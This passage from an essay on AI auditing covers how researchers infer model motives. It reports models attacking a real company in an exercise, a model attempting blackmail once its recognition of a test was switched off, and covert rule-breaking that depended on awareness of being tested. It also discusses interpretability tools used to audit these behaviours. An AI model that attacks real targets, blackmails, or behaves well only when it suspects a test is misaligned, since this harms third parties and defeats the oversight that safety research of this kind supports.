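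Another test supports the claim that the model's reasoning was biased. Separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the evidence from the incident one piece at a time and judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

None of the three motives alone fits all of these results, but a mixture might. Mixtures make it hard to separate what a model believes from what it cares about. Suppose a model carries on whenever the probability of real harm, multiplied by how much it cares about harm, is below 1. A model that sees a 5% chance of harm and cares about it with strength 10 carries on, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. So does a model that sees an 80% chance and cares with strength 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If we convince both that the harm is certain, the products become 10 and 0.5, so the first model stops and the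 second carries on.

The outright statement was a test of this sort, and the model's response suggests that it did mind attacking real targets. But the reason might have been that the attack would hurt someone, or that real targets were against the rules of the exercise. This difference mattered in an incident involving another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it, assuming that this was permitted. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. For Opus 4.7, at least, permission seems to have mattered more than the fact that the company was real.

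Anthropic also searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning. It found no single root cause, although newer models showed less of the bias.

### How far to trust internal readings

Anthropic tried to read Mythos 5's motive directly from its internal activity, using natural language autoencoders, which translate that activity into English. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Some translations of the model's later answers described it as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was then writing an argument that its targets were simulated, so the translations might only have been describing that text.

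*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the translator learns. One copy of the language model turns a pattern of activity into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt pattern closely matches the original.

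This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, because a false sentence would work just as well if the second copy had learned which pattern it stood for. Both copies are capable language models, so they could also add conclusions of their own, a little like the alignment maps that did the computation themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with independent methods. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, auditors with the translator did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

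Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic is relying more on such tools, despite their faults, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It does not yet consider its tools for translating internal activity reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

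Other ways of looking inside a model have had mixed success. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that around 2024 and 2025, different teams mapped concepts in the same model and got different results. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. More recently, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the poles examined in one large model have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this an important result that some people have oversold.

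If Cammarata is right, auditors will have less freedom in how they label a model's parts, but they will still have to work out how the model uses them. A neuron that responds to users' approval could help a model seek approval, avoid it or write a story about someone who craves it. Neurons may be more immediately useful for studying what training changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in retrained models with the same neuron before retraining, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

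### Whether auditors need the motive

Some researchers would rather judge their tools by practical results than by whether they reveal a model's true workings. Smith and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and began choosing problems on which it could measure progress. It makes sense to judge audits the same way. On this view, an audit succeeds if it lets people predict what a model will do and correct it when necessary. If two accounts of a model's motive support the same predictions and corrections, auditors can use whichever is more convenient.

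OpenAI's experiment with Astra's weights is an example. Subtracting the effect of one dataset closed the gap, and nobody needed to know whether Astra had been squeamish or obstructive. (OpenAI doesn't normally adjust models this way, so it was an experiment and not a finished repair.)

An audit could fail to distinguish two motives if they lead to different behaviour only in situations nobody has tested. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail a supervisor. As the model read the emails that set up the scenario, its internal activity registered words such as "fake" and "fictional". When researchers switched off those signals, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its earlier good behaviour fitted both "it avoids blackmail" and "it avoids blackmail when it recognises a test", but only the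 second predicted the change.

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that special training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a set of tests. But The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains that the rate of covert actions rose when researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning, and fell when they added such signs. Some of the improvement may therefore have depended on the models' awareness of being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo found its tests of GPT-6 Astra much less informative because Astra so often detected that it was being tested.

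A pragmatist can reply that these audits failed by the pragmatic standard, since they predicted the models' behaviour badly, and that the remedy is to test in more situations, including ones where a model doesn't suspect a test. That seems right, but auditors can't test everything, and they use ideas about motive to decide where to look. They wouldn't think to switch off a model's signs of recognising a test, for example, unless they suspected that its good behaviour depended on them.

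If two accounts of a model's motives predict different behaviour in an untested situation, the choice between them is only underdetermined by the current evidence, and testing that situation could settle it. If they predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, a pragmatist loses no predictions by choosing either. The difficult cases are situations that auditors can't safely create, such as giving a model real control over its own training. Auditors then have to predict the model's behaviour from an account of its motives, and two accounts that fit every test result so far could give opposite predictions.
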